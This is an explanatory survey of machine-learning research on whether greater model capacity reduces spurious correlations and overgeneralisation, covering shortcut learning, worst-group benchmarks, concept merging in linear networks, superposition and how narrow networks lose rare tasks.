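# Does greater model capacity reduce spurious correlations and overgeneralisation?

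## Capacity, compression, spurious correlation and overgeneralisation

A neural network learns by adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output, until its outputs match the answers in a set of training examples. In doing so it forms internal representations, which are patterns of activity, and it distinguishes inputs by giving them different patterns. Representational capacity is the number of distinctions these representations can hold. Machine-learning researchers disagree about whether greater capacity reduces two kinds of error. One is relying on a spurious correlation, where a cue merely happened to accompany the right answer in training. The other is overgeneralisation, which is applying a sound rule to cases it does not fit.

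Greater capacity does not necessarily reduce spurious correlations and overgeneralisation. A small network cannot store every exception in its data, so it relies on rough rules that are sometimes wrong. A large network can keep the same rough rules and memorise the exceptions one at a time, which produces perfect results on the training examples but no improvement on new ones. For example, it can memorise that one particular photograph shows a cow on a beach without learning what a cow looks like.

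### Two errors, and one way to get both

A core feature is a property of the input that is relevant to the answer wherever the task occurs, such as the animal's shape when deciding whether a photograph shows a cow. A spurious correlation is a link between a cue and the answer that holds in the training data but fails elsewhere, such as the one between grass and cows. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, describe it as a pairing of a label with an attribute that also occurs with other labels, so a model that predicts the label from the attribute alone will get some inputs wrong. A shortcut is a decision rule that relies on such a cue.

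A model that relies on a shortcut can appear successful for a long time. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, describe a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible in the scan, and based its predictions largely on that hospital's pneumonia rate. They also trained a network on a toy dataset in which stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could sort these by shape, by location or by counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Testing it on new images with the same layout could not reveal which rule it had learned. It had learned location, and its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes were moved.

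Overgeneralisation is a different failure from relying on a spurious correlation. It means applying a rule or behaviour learned on some cases to cases where it does not hold, though the rule may work well within its range. For example, "birds can fly" is true of canaries but not of penguins. Flight still has a good deal to do with being a bird, whereas grass has nothing to do with being a cow. The rule about birds only needs a limit on where it applies, while a classifier that identifies cows by the grass around them must learn to use a different feature.

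Spurious correlations and overgeneralisation can both come from concept merging, where two concepts have the same or overlapping representations, so that what a model learns about one carries over to the other. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, solved an example exactly. Their simplified network learns the properties of a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. Both animals can move, and each item also has one property of its own (the canary can fly, the salmon can swim, the oak has bark, the rose has petals). The network learns broad distinctions before fine ones because the broad ones account for more of the data. It therefore separates animals from plants before it separates birds from fish, and between these two stages its prediction that a salmon can fly goes up. Children make similar errors, such as believing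 that worms have bones.

That network has enough capacity to represent the finer distinction, so the error disappears with further training. With only one unit in the middle layer, the error remains. The solution with the smallest squared error for those four items then gives the canary and the salmon the same representation, scoring each of them 1 for moving, 0.5 for flying and 0.5 for swimming.

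A network that merges its representations of canaries and salmon overgeneralises, whereas one that merged a cow with its pasture would learn a shortcut, because an empty field would then set off the same internal signal as the animal. Geirhos and colleagues mention a network that labelled a green hillside with no animals on it as a herd of grazing sheep. Such a merger would be expected to produce this kind of error, but the error does not prove that one occurred. A network might represent sheep and hillsides separately and still give the hillside too much weight in its decision, in which case extra capacity would not obviously help. Much of the later disagreement is about how often each of these happens.

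### What stands in for capacity

Researchers don't count a network's distinctions directly, so they use proxies. The most common is the number of parameters. Others are width, the number of units in a layer, and rank, the number of independent directions in which a layer's output can vary (the one-unit network above has rank one). In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) study a simplified setting where many regression tasks share one encoder. They prove that the best encoder of width N keeps exactly N features, so width equals capacity in that setting. Width doesn't exactly match capacity in real networks, because a layer can hold more features than it has dimensions (superposition).

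Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) also measured storage in bits in *How much do language models memorize?* They trained language models on random strings, which contain no patterns to learn, so anything a model retains is memorised. They then calculated how many fewer bits the strings took up when compressed using the model. As the amount of data grew, the total levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the precision of the parameters from 16 bits to 32 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

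This figure varies between studies. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) gives 0.78 or 0.83 bits per parameter, depending on how one fits the line, for transformers (the standard design for language models) considerably narrower than those Morris and colleagues used. The method also relies on random strings, so it measures how much arbitrary material a network can store, not whether it keeps concepts separate. A network may have ample capacity and still fail to tell birds from fish if nothing in its training rewarded the distinction.

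### Compression pressure, and what changes along with size

Compression pressure is the amount there is to represent in the training data divided by the model's capacity. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters and a training set of 15 trillion tokens (word fragments), which takes up around 7 terabytes on disk. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the model could store about 3.6 gigabytes, so the raw text is nearly two thousand times its capacity. The true ratio is smaller because text is repetitive and compresses well, but it is still far above one.

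Training a model of fixed size on more varied data increases the pressure to compress, but adding a second copy of the same data does not. A larger model trained on the same data is under less pressure. However, developers with bigger budgets tend to increase both model size and data, so a larger model may be under no less pressure than its predecessor.

Pressure to compress can help a model generalise as well as confuse it. When Morris and colleagues moved from random strings to real text, their models memorised individual passages until capacity ran out, and only then began to replace those memories with reusable patterns. This suggests that a model with room to memorise all its training data is under less pressure to learn general rules.

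Three other things often change together with size, and a comparison that lets them vary cannot say what size did.

The amount of data is the most obvious of them. Huang and colleagues start from a standard formula for how a model's loss (its average penalty for wrong predictions) falls with the number of parameters N and the amount of data D:

$$L(N,D) = L_0 + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

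L₀ is the loss that no model can remove, and A, B, α and β are constants fitted to experiments. More data shrinks the last term but does not change the middle one. Further training on more data can therefore remove part of a small model's shortfall, but the rest would remain even with unlimited data. Huang and colleagues call this argument phenomenological because the formula need not hold in the limit.

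Regularisation covers measures that stop a model from fitting its training data too closely, such as a penalty on large parameter values. It restricts how a model uses its capacity without changing the parameter count. The length of training also matters, as in the salmon example. Both effects can be substantial. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) trained the same type of image network, ResNet-50, under several regimes. Its accuracy on the kind of photograph it handled worst ranged from 6.7% to 60.0% without a change in size.

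### Measuring reliance on a false cue

Average accuracy hides shortcuts, because the cue is right most of the time. The usual remedy is to sort examples into groups by label and cue together, written g = (y, a), where y is the label and a is the cue. Cows on grass form one group and cows on beaches another. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, define worst-group error as the highest error rate in any group:

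$$\mathrm{Err}_{\mathrm{wg}} = \max_{g}\ \Pr(\text{the model is wrong} \mid g)$$

Worst-group accuracy is one minus this. Most studies of the subject use some or all of the same three datasets.

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues made the Waterbirds dataset by placing photographs of birds on new backgrounds. The label is waterbird or landbird, and the cue is whether the background is water or land. According to the group counts in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023), 98.4% of the training images with a land background show a landbird, and 85.2% of those with a water background show a waterbird.

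CelebA is a collection of celebrity faces in which the label is whether the person is blond and the cue is gender. Gender predicts the label much better for men than for women, because 98% of the men are not blond, while only 24% of the women are blond.

The task in MultiNLI is to decide whether the second sentence in a pair follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The cue is a negation word such as "never" or "nothing", which the people who wrote the sentences often used in contradictions.

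Ordinary training, known as empirical risk minimisation, minimises the average loss over all examples. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images in Waterbirds show a waterbird on land. A network could misclassify all 56 and still score 98.8% on images in the same proportions, so those images have little influence on ordinary training. Reweighting divides the loss on each example by its group's share of the training data, so every group counts equally and each waterbird on land counts as much as 62 landbirds on land. The method requires knowing every training example's group. It also loses effectiveness on overparameterised models, which are large enough to fit every training example without error, because a loss close to zero stays close to zero under any weight.

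The training objective affects how model size changes worst-group performance. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues found that larger models did worse on the worst group under reweighting, whereas *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* (2021) found that under ordinary training larger models sometimes did better and generally did no worse.

Worst-group accuracy is a useful number, but it does not measure reliance on the cue. A model that gets better at everything will get better on its worst group too. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, make this precise. In the typical case, where the worst group is one in which the cue points the wrong way, their theorem gives

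$$\mathrm{Err}_{\mathrm{wg}} = \Phi\left(\tfrac{1}{2}S - \tfrac{1}{2}C\right)$$

Here S is the strength of the cue in the model's decision, C is the strength of the core feature, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the difference into an error rate. If S and C are both 1, the worst-group error is 50%, and the error where the cue agrees with the label (which flips the sign of S) is about 16%. If a better model raises C to 3 and leaves S at 1, these errors fall to about 16% and 2%. Worst-group accuracy rises by 34 points even though the strength of the cue hasn't changed.

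The gap between groups has shrunk in this example as well, from 34 points to 14. *Out of Spuriousity* (2024) treats a large drop from average to worst-group accuracy as a strong sign of reliance on the cue. That seems fair, but a drop that shrinks as models improve is weaker evidence of less reliance than it looks. A record worst-group score also doesn't mean that the gap has closed. In *AGRO* (2022), the language model DeBERTa reached the best worst-group accuracy then reported for ordinary training on MultiNLI, but it scored 75.8% on the group defined by the negation cue, against 87.0% overall. The weaker RoBERTa showed a gap as well.

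A gap can also have causes other than the cue. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, compared how well an ordinary network and a reweighted one account for the labels in the worst group. If the cue makes that group hard, reweighting should help a lot. Their statistic, the logarithm of the ratio between the two, was 2.39 for CelebA and 1.32 for Waterbirds, but −0.15 for MultiNLI, where reweighting did not help. They also built a control dataset of animals and plants from Asia and Europe, in which a simple classifier could not identify the continent from the image better than chance. Accuracy still varied between the groups, with a standard deviation of 6.5 points. A poor score on MultiNLI in particular may therefore be weak evidence of reliance on negation words.

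The more direct test is to change the cue and hold everything else fixed, as Geirhos and colleagues did when they moved the stars and moons. This test is less common, partly because it requires new data.

### Three positions

One view is that larger models make fewer of both errors because they can represent different concepts separately. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, one writer's interpretation of what the interpretability researcher believes, attributes to him the theory that models without the capacity for full concepts rely on confused ones. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues set out the opposing view, that spare capacity lets a model keep using the false cue for most cases and memorise the exceptions. Others hold that the errors depend on the training data and that size matters little. They argue that when the false cue and the core feature both fit every example, as with the stars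 and moons, a network of any size cannot learn from the data which one its designers meant.

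## The case that small models merge concepts that large models can separate

The view that larger models make fewer of both errors depends on a chain of reasoning about what happens when a model runs out of room. Several writers have contributed parts of it. Put together, the argument is:

1. The training data contain more distinctions than a small model can hold.
2. Training keeps the distinctions that reduce the loss most.
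3. Concepts that differ only in the missing distinctions, which will usually be similar concepts, come to share a representation.
4. What the model learns about one of these concepts then leaks to the others.
5. A larger model has room for the missing distinctions, so it has no need to share.

If this is right, extra capacity should reduce overgeneralisation, along with those shortcuts that come from merging a thing with its usual surroundings.

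The last premise has a gap in it, however. A model that has no need to share a representation may share it anyway.

### Children, linear networks and confused concepts

The link between compact storage and generalisation is older than modern neural networks. McClelland and Rogers, in *The Parallel Distributed Processing Approach to Semantic Cognition*, describe an early proposal by Quillian in which memory is a tree of concepts. Facts true of all animals are stored at one level and facts specific to canaries lower down, so finding out whether a canary breathes means searching up the tree. Storing each widely shared fact only once saves space, and it also means that a newly discovered animal immediately inherits everything known about animals in general.

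In *Précis of Semantic Cognition*, Rogers and McClelland (2008) account for semantic knowledge with a neural network instead of a tree. Facts about different items pass through the same connections, so the network tends to give similar properties to items with similar internal representations, even when it shouldn't. The phenomena covered include how concepts differentiate in early childhood, and beliefs that children and adults hold even though direct experience seems to contradict them. Rogers and McClelland write in *A Parallel Distributed Processing approach to semantic cognition* that infants' first conceptual skills cover only broad categories and later extend to subtler distinctions. Young children also overextend common names, such as by calling other four-legged animals dogs. That mistake makes sense if a child learns the name before learning to distinguish dogs from similar animals.

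Networks learn distinctions in the same order, as in Saxe and colleagues' example of the canary and the salmon. But that network learned the finer distinctions through more training, without getting bigger. The example therefore supports the premise that properties leak between merged concepts better than the premise that small models lack room to separate them.

The mathematics of Saxe and colleagues shows where size comes in. They take the table of items and properties that the network has to learn and break it into modes, using a standard technique called singular value decomposition. Each mode pairs a pattern across items (animals against plants, say) with a pattern across properties, and its strength s measures how much of the table it explains. A linear network with one hidden layer learns a mode in a time of about

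$$t \approx \frac{\tau}{s}\,\ln\frac{s}{\varepsilon}$$

where τ sets the time scale and ε is the small strength that the mode starts with. Strong modes therefore come first. The network also cannot hold more modes than it has hidden units, which is why longer training could not correct the one-unit network's error about the salmon.

In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), Evan Hubinger describes Olah's view of how easily people can understand a model's internal workings as the model gets more powerful. Very simple models are easy to understand. Somewhat stronger ones are messy because they rely on confused concepts. Even stronger models have crisper concepts, up to around human-level performance, after which the concepts may stay crisp but become alien. The example is that the image classifier InceptionV1 is easier to interpret than the older AlexNet.

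This is thin evidence for an effect of capacity. InceptionV1 is deeper and more accurate than AlexNet but has only about a tenth as many parameters, so by parameter count, the most common measure of capacity, the example suggests the opposite. In a comment in *Is the “Valley of Confused Abstractions” real?*, Olah says he drew the curve for a talk in about 2017 as a vague intuition that may or may not be true. He lists other possible explanations, including that the newer image models trained on harder datasets and so overfitted less, and that the pattern may be specific to vision. The same post quotes an objection from Neel Nanda, another interpretability researcher, that one-layer language models are easier to interpret than large ones.

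Interpretability is also an indirect measure of merging concepts, because a single neuron may respond to unrelated things even when the pattern of activity across many neurons distinguishes them.

### A penguin in one, two and three dimensions

A small example shows how the premises fit together. The columns of this table stand for canary, robin, penguin and salmon, and the rows for flying, having feathers and swimming:

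$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

A linear network with k hidden units can do no better than the rank-k table closest to M in squared error. To find it, one multiplies M by its transpose:

$$MM^{T} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 2 & 0 \\ 2 & 3 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

The eigenvalues of this matrix are (5 + √21)/2 ≈ 4.79, then 2, then (5 − √21)/2 ≈ 0.21. They are the squared strengths of the three modes. The matching eigenvectors give each mode's pattern across flying, feathers and swimming:

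$$u_1 = (0.559,\ 0.780,\ 0.280)$$
$$u_2 = (0.447,\ 0,\ -0.894)$$
$$u_3 = (-0.698,\ 0.625,\ -0.349)$$

The true entries for the penguin are p = (0, 1, 1). The rank-k table replaces p with its projection onto the first k patterns, so each mode adds its own flying entry multiplied by u · p to the score for "penguin flies":

- The first mode adds 0.559 × (0.780 + 0.280) = 0.593.
- The second adds 0.447 × (0 − 0.894) = −0.400.
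- The third adds −0.698 × (0.625 − 0.349) = −0.193.

The running totals are 0.59, 0.19 and 0.

| Hidden units | Penguin flies | Penguin has feathers | Penguin swims | Squared error over the whole table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.30 | 2.21 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.83 | 1.10 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

With one hidden unit, every item gets the same mixture of properties in a different amount. The score for flying is always 0.72 times the score for feathers, so the network predicts that anything with feathers flies to some extent, and it scores the penguin higher for flying than for swimming. A second unit separates the fliers from the swimmers and corrects the penguin's scores, so that swimming is higher. The third mode mostly separates the penguin from the salmon and accounts for only 3% of the sum of squares in the table. Dropping either of the other modes instead would increase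 a two-unit network's error far more.

Extra width cannot separate items that the training data never distinguish. The canary and the robin have identical entries in this table, so a network that learns the table from small initial weights gives them the same representation at any width.

The other complication is that the network can overgeneralise facts it learns later. Suppose it learns a new fact about the canary alone, and only its output weights change. The fact carries over to other items in proportion to how much their representations overlap with the canary's. With the representations that Saxe and colleagues derive, the penguin's score on the new fact is 0.79 of the canary's with one hidden unit, 0.38 with two and 0.33 with three. The network with three units makes no mistakes on the original table, but it still gives the penguin a third of the canary's score on any new fact about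 the canary, because both birds have feathers.

Applying a new fact about canaries to other birds helps if the fact is that canaries have beaks, but misleads if it is that they sing. A network that represented every item completely separately would never make that mistake, but it would have to learn about each bird's beak individually. The argument for capacity therefore has to be that a larger model shares representations where doing so helps, not that less sharing is always better, and having more hidden units doesn't guarantee this.

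Noise in the data limits what width can do as well. Saxe and colleagues analyse a category buried in a large table of unrelated entries. A property of the category appears in its members with probability p, and everything else in the table appears with a lower probability q. The network can learn the category only if its coherence

$$\mathcal{C} = \frac{(p-q)^2}{q(1-q)} \cdot \frac{K_o K_f}{\sqrt{N_o N_f}}$$

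is greater than 1. The category has K_o items and K_f properties, and the whole table has N_o items and N_f properties. Take a table of 1,000 items and 1,600 properties, with p = 0.6 and q = 0.2. A category of 40 items and 40 properties has a coherence of 1.26, so the network learns it. One of 30 by 30 has a coherence of 0.71 and gets lost in the noise. The width of the network doesn't appear in the formula, so adding hidden units would not rescue the smaller category.

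The penguin example also exaggerates the problem for small networks, because it allows only linear ones. If the canary and the robin are at 1 on a line, the penguin at 0 and the salmon at −1, a single dimension is enough to get all twelve entries right with the rule "flies if above 0.5, has feathers if above −0.5, swims if below 0.5". Real networks include nonlinear steps that can act like these thresholds, so they can often distinguish more things than they have dimensions.

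### Fitting more features than dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied how a network does this in general. Their network receives n features, which stand for properties of an input such as "contains a floppy ear". It squeezes them into m dimensions, with m smaller than n, and then tries to reconstruct them:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{T}h + b)$$

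Each column W_i of the matrix W is the direction that represents feature i, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. When only feature i is active, with strength 1, the output for another feature j receives interference equal to W_j · W_i, the overlap between the two directions.

Without the ReLU, the trade-off looks approximately like this:

$$L \sim \sum_i I_i\left(1-\lVert W_i\rVert^2\right)^2 + \sum_{i \neq j} I_j\,(W_j \cdot W_i)^2$$

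Here I_i is the importance of feature i. The first sum falls as the network represents more features, and the second rises as their directions overlap. A linear network never gains from representing more than m features, so it keeps only the m most important. The ReLU changes this by removing negative interference, and a slightly negative b also removes small positive interference.

The filtering works only if few features are active at once, because interference from several active features adds up. The number of features a network represents therefore depends on sparsity, the fraction of the time that a feature is absent. Elhage and colleagues trained a network with five features and two dimensions. When the features were always present, it represented two of them at right angles and ignored the other three. At 80% sparsity it represented four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions.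 The two features in such a pair cancel when both are present. At 90% sparsity it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

Interference between two features becomes weaker as a network gets wider. If we rotate the axes so that one direction of length 1 lies along the first axis, its overlap with a second, random direction of length 1 is the second direction's first coordinate. In m dimensions, the squares of the second direction's coordinates add up to 1 and, by symmetry, each averages 1/m. The mean squared overlap is therefore 0.01 in 100 dimensions and 0.0001 in 10,000. The typical overlap is the square root of this, 0.1 and 0.01 respectively, so a network needs a hundred times the width to cut interference by a factor of ten.

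When there are far more features than dimensions, carefully chosen feature directions overlap almost as much on average as random ones. The smallest possible mean squared overlap between r unit vectors in m dimensions is (r − m)/(m(r − 1)). For 50,000 vectors in 1,000 dimensions, this is 0.00098, compared with 0.001 for random vectors.

Superposition makes the first premise harder to apply, since a network of width m may hold many more than m distinctions. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, worked out roughly how many. They trained the same kind of toy network on 10,000 equally common and equally important features, with an average of 50 active at a time. Narrow networks divided the features into two groups, one that they represented well and one that they left out almost entirely. Above a critical width, every feature had a direction of its own. That width grows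 as

$$m^{*} \sim \bar{E}\,\log\frac{n}{\bar{E}}$$

where n is the number of features and Ē is the average number active at once. The formula gives about 265 for these settings, up to a constant factor. Doubling the total number of features would raise it to only about 300, but doubling the number active at once would raise it to about 460. How crowded a typical input is thus matters more than how many concepts exist.

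The critical width also separates two kinds of failure. Below it, the network doesn't represent some features at all, so it could not distinguish two concepts that differed only in a missing feature. Guo and colleagues found that the loss falls slowly with width in this range. Above the critical width, the network represents every feature, and the remaining error comes from interference, which makes the loss fall roughly as 1/m. The merging argument therefore describes narrow networks well, but wider ones are better described as having a separate, somewhat noisy representation for each concept.

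### Evidence from language models

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, asked which situation real language models are in. They began with toy networks of 1,000 features and between 10 and 100 dimensions, and controlled superposition through weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every training step. With strong weight decay, the networks represented only about as many features as they had dimensions, with little overlap between them. When Liu and colleagues reversed the decay, so that each feature's vector grew or shrank towards length 1, the networks represented nearly all the features, with overlapping vectors.

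Among networks of the same width, those with more superposition had lower loss. Overlap between features is therefore not a defect in itself, because a small network that avoided it would have to leave features out.

Width also had a more predictable effect when superposition was strong. In larger toy networks, with 10,240 features and a width m of between 8 and 1,024 dimensions, Liu and colleagues fitted the loss as a power of 1/m. The exponent was 1.01, 1.0 and 0.89 for three very different patterns of feature frequency. With weak superposition, the loss came from features that the network had dropped, so the rate at which it fell depended on the pattern. The rarest features were an exception even under strong superposition. The network packed them into a small region where they overlapped heavily with one another, and in some cases extra width hardly reduced the overlap.

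Liu and colleagues then examined four families of openly available language models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, ranging from around 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They looked at the final matrix of each model, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary. Such a model has to fit more than fifty thousand tokens into a few thousand dimensions at most. No row had shrunk to zero, so the models represented every token, and the mean squared overlap between rows fell roughly as 1/m. The measurements were noisy enough that Liu and colleagues did not fit a line to them. They did fit the models' loss on four collections of text, using the formula

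$$L = \frac{C_m}{m^{\alpha_m}} + L_{\backslash m}$$

in which the second term does not depend on width. They found α_m = 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the 1 that the toy model predicts. At that rate, doubling the width removes about 47% of the first term.

This is good evidence that wider language models have less interference on average. It is weaker evidence that reduced interference explains the fall in loss, because the larger models in each family are also deeper. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that errors in the models' intermediate processing also contribute to the loss, and that they don't know how quickly those errors fall with depth.

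The mean squared overlap is also a poor measure of merging. In a model with 50,000 tokens and a width of 1,000, suppose every token had ten close relatives, each with an overlap of 0.5. Related words would then share a great deal, but this would add only 10 × 0.25 / 50,000 = 0.00005 to the mean squared overlap, compared with 0.001 from chance alone. The 1/m trend would look almost the same with or without this sharing.

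### Random noise and systematic overlap

Random superposition does not produce the kind of spurious correlations that matter here. In a network with 1,000 dimensions, the directions for "cow" and "grass" would overlap by about 0.03 by chance. The overlap would be negative as often as positive, and "cow" would be just as likely to overlap with "beach" or "invoice". A classifier that relies on pasture, however, consistently makes the same mistake across images. Limited capacity could cause that mistake only if the network gave "cow" and "grass" overlapping directions because the two are related.

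Elhage and colleagues found that toy networks sometimes merge features when they lack room to represent them separately. They trained the networks on data in which certain features always appeared together, as fur, ears and eyes tend to in pictures of animals. The networks represented these features at right angles if there was room, side by side if there was less, and as a single merged feature if there was less still. When two features merge, the network keeps their sum, (a + b)/√2, and discards their difference, (a − b)/√2.

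Small models merge correlated features because the difference between those features has little variance. If two features each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, their sum divided by √2 has a variance of 1.9, and their difference divided by √2 has a variance of 0.1. Keeping the difference therefore reduces squared error by only a nineteenth as much as keeping the sum, so a network trained to minimise squared error drops the difference first. A network with a spare dimension would still gain a little by keeping it. If the correlation were exactly 1, the difference would always be zero, and a network of any size would gain nothing by keeping it.

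Features merged more readily when they occurred more often. In one experiment, Elhage and colleagues gave a two-dimensional network three pairs of features that always appeared together. None merged when each pair was present up to about 5% of the time. One pair merged at 5 to 15%, two at 15 to 20%, and all three at 25 to 50%. This fits the premise that features merge when a network is short of space, though here space was short because more features were present at once, while the network's width stayed the same.

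Another of their experiments goes against the premise that related concepts are the ones that share dimensions. They gave a network with ten dimensions two sets of ten features, where the features in each set always appeared together. The features within each set ended up almost perfectly at right angles to each other, while features from different sets overlapped. Features that appear together have the most opportunity to interfere with each other, so separating them helps more. That network would represent cow and grass in separate directions, and cow would overlap with something that is never in the same picture.

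Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, repeated the exercise with correlations from real text. Their features were the 10,000 most common words in a collection of Wikipedia articles, excluding words such as prepositions, and their network had to reconstruct which of them occurred in a passage. Related words formed clear clusters when the network had 200 dimensions and weaker clusters when it had 800, as the capacity argument predicts. This evidence comes from two-dimensional projections of the word vectors, which show the trend but don't measure it well.

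Interference is useful in these clusters. A passage that contains "December" probably contains "Christmas" too, so an overlap between the two words helps the network reconstruct both. Prieto and colleagues point out that the overlap fits less well when the correlations in new data differ from those in training. A passage about December in a country that doesn't celebrate Christmas would still slightly raise the score for "Christmas", unless the ReLU filtered out the interference. This is a spurious correlation caused by the way the network saves space.

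The clusters came back when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay to the network with 800 dimensions. Reconstructing each word from its own nearly separate direction takes a total squared weight of about 10,000, one unit for each word. Using the shared structure takes about 800, one for each dimension. A penalty on large weights therefore favours sharing even in a network that has room for more separation. In the experiments of Liu and colleagues, where the features were independent, weight decay instead made the network drop some of them. In both cases the network behaved as if it were narrower. Developers often train language models with weight decay, so a large parameter count alone doesn't show that a model has stopped sharing.

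Cows and grass are related because they appear together, whereas canaries and penguins are related because they resemble each other, even though they seldom appear in the same picture. Elhage and colleagues found that their toy networks tended to put features that never appear together in opposite directions, which would keep the representations of canaries and penguins far apart. But when a model learns to predict text, Liu and colleagues note, "I like" can lead to either "cats" or "dogs", and such sentences pull the representations of the two words together. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) also argues that overlap between related features can carry meaning and need not be a side effect of fitting many features into few dimensions.

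In their derivation for language models, Liu and colleagues assume, but do not measure, that widening the model shrinks only the random overlap between words. The overlap that comes from words being interchangeable depends on the data and stays constant. If they are right, a wider model will have less accidental overlap between "cats" and "invoices", but "cats" and "dogs" will stay close as long as people use the two words in the same places.

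## Why small and compressed models lose rare cases and exceptions

A network with too little capacity loses the distinctions that reduce average loss least, including any that matter in only one example out of ten thousand. Huang and colleagues expressed this as an exact rule for a simplified network, then looked for the same pattern in language models of different sizes.

### Which features a narrow network keeps

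In the simplified network, many regression tasks share one encoder of width N. Each task has a frequency π, its share of the training examples, and a list of features. Each feature has a strength λ, which measures how much of the task's answer depends on it. No two tasks have a feature in common. The network also receives the identity of the task with each example and has a separate output layer for each task. Huang and colleagues prove that the best encoder keeps the N features with the highest utility:

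$$u = \pi \times \lambda$$

Take two tasks, one making up 95% of the examples and the other 5%, and let both have features with strengths of 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. The features then enter in this order:

| Width needed | Feature | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Frequent task, first | 0.950 |
| 2 | Frequent task, second | 0.238 |
| 3 | Frequent task, third | 0.106 |
| 4 | Frequent task, fourth | 0.059 |
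| 5 | Rare task, first | 0.050 |
| 6 | Frequent task, fifth | 0.038 |

A network of width 4 removes 87% of the error on the frequent task and none of the error on the rare one. Adding a fifth unit removes 61% of the error on the rare task, but the network doesn't learn that task's second feature until width 10.

The network of width 4 is large enough to learn the rare task. If it trained on that task alone, it would remove 87% of the error there too. It fails because learning the frequent task's finer details reduces the average loss more. Longer training doesn't help. Huang and colleagues trained networks of six widths on 32 tasks for a million steps, ten times their usual number, and the error on the tasks that didn't fit stayed about as high as a constant guess would give.

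Utility is the product of a feature's strength and its task's frequency, so a strong feature of a rare task can have higher utility than a weak feature of a common one. More examples of a rare task can also compensate for less width. If the rare task made up 25% of the data in the example above, the model would learn its first feature at width 2.

### Why rare lessons fade

The utility rule describes the best encoder, but a network still has to find it while seeing the rare task only occasionally. Huang and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a single neuron and two tasks whose directions are at right angles. The neuron points almost exactly along the frequent task's direction, at a small angle θ towards the rare one. With a learning rate of η, an update on a rare example multiplies θ by about 1 + 2η, and an update on a frequent example multiplies it by about 1 − 2η. If η is 0.01 and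 19 frequent examples come between each rare one and the next, a full cycle multiplies θ by

$$1.02 \times 0.98^{19} \approx 0.69$$

The neuron therefore loses about 31% of its alignment with the rare task in every cycle, even though each rare example improves it a little.

In a wide network, the frequent tasks stop causing this damage once the network has learned them, because examples that produce almost no error cause almost no change to the parameters. Huang and colleagues prove a bound on the size of the combined update G_F from the frequent tasks:

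$$\lVert G_F \rVert \le 2\sqrt{\lambda_1\,\delta_F}$$

Here δ_F is the part of the frequent tasks that the network has not yet captured, and λ₁ is the utility of their strongest feature. In the two-task example, an encoder devoted to the frequent task can lower this bound to 0.89 at width 4 and 0.19 at width 100.

To separate the effect of forgetting from that of frequency, Huang and colleagues withheld a rare task's examples for up to 1,280 steps and then supplied them in a single batch, so the total number stayed the same. Narrow networks learned something from each batch but lost it before the next one, while wide networks kept enough to build on. Longer gaps hurt performance at every width, but most in narrow networks.

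### Rare tasks in language models

Huang and colleagues then trained language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text, using the openly available OLMo design. All but the smallest had 16 layers, so this comparison, unlike Liu and colleagues', doesn't mix the effects of width and depth.

They inserted examples of two invented tasks into the text. Both tasks use 100 tokens picked at random from the vocabulary, each with a hidden value from 0 to 99. In one task, the model sees two of these tokens and has to predict whether the first has the lower value. In the other, it has to add the two values, starting again from 0 after 99. Half of the 10,000 possible pairs for each task never appeared in training, so a model that had only memorised its training pairs would fail on the rest. The inserted examples ranged in frequency from about 1,000 per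 batch of text to one every ten batches.

Larger models learned the tasks even when these appeared less often in training. They were also more accurate on pairs absent from their training data, so they had learned the hidden values and not just memorised answers. On the addition task, only larger models trained on it relatively often went from memorising the training pairs to solving new ones.

The effect of model size depended on how often comparison examples appeared in training. With roughly 10 to 100 examples in each batch, models that were equally good at predicting ordinary text were about equally good at the comparison task, whatever their size, but larger models reached the same performance with less data. With one example per batch, the smaller models stopped improving one after another while the larger ones continued to improve. Even one example per batch adds up to about 50,000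 over the whole run, enough to go through the 5,000 training pairs ten times.

The models' internal representations matched these results. In a model that had learned the comparison task, a single direction in an early layer's activity encoded the order of the 100 tokens. When Huang and colleagues replaced a token's position along this direction with another token's, the model's answer changed to fit the new value in 96% of tests. For addition, they looked for wave-like patterns that repeat as the values go round from 0 to 99, which earlier research had found in networks that solve this problem. Both kinds of feature were more fully present in larger models and in models that had seen the task more often.

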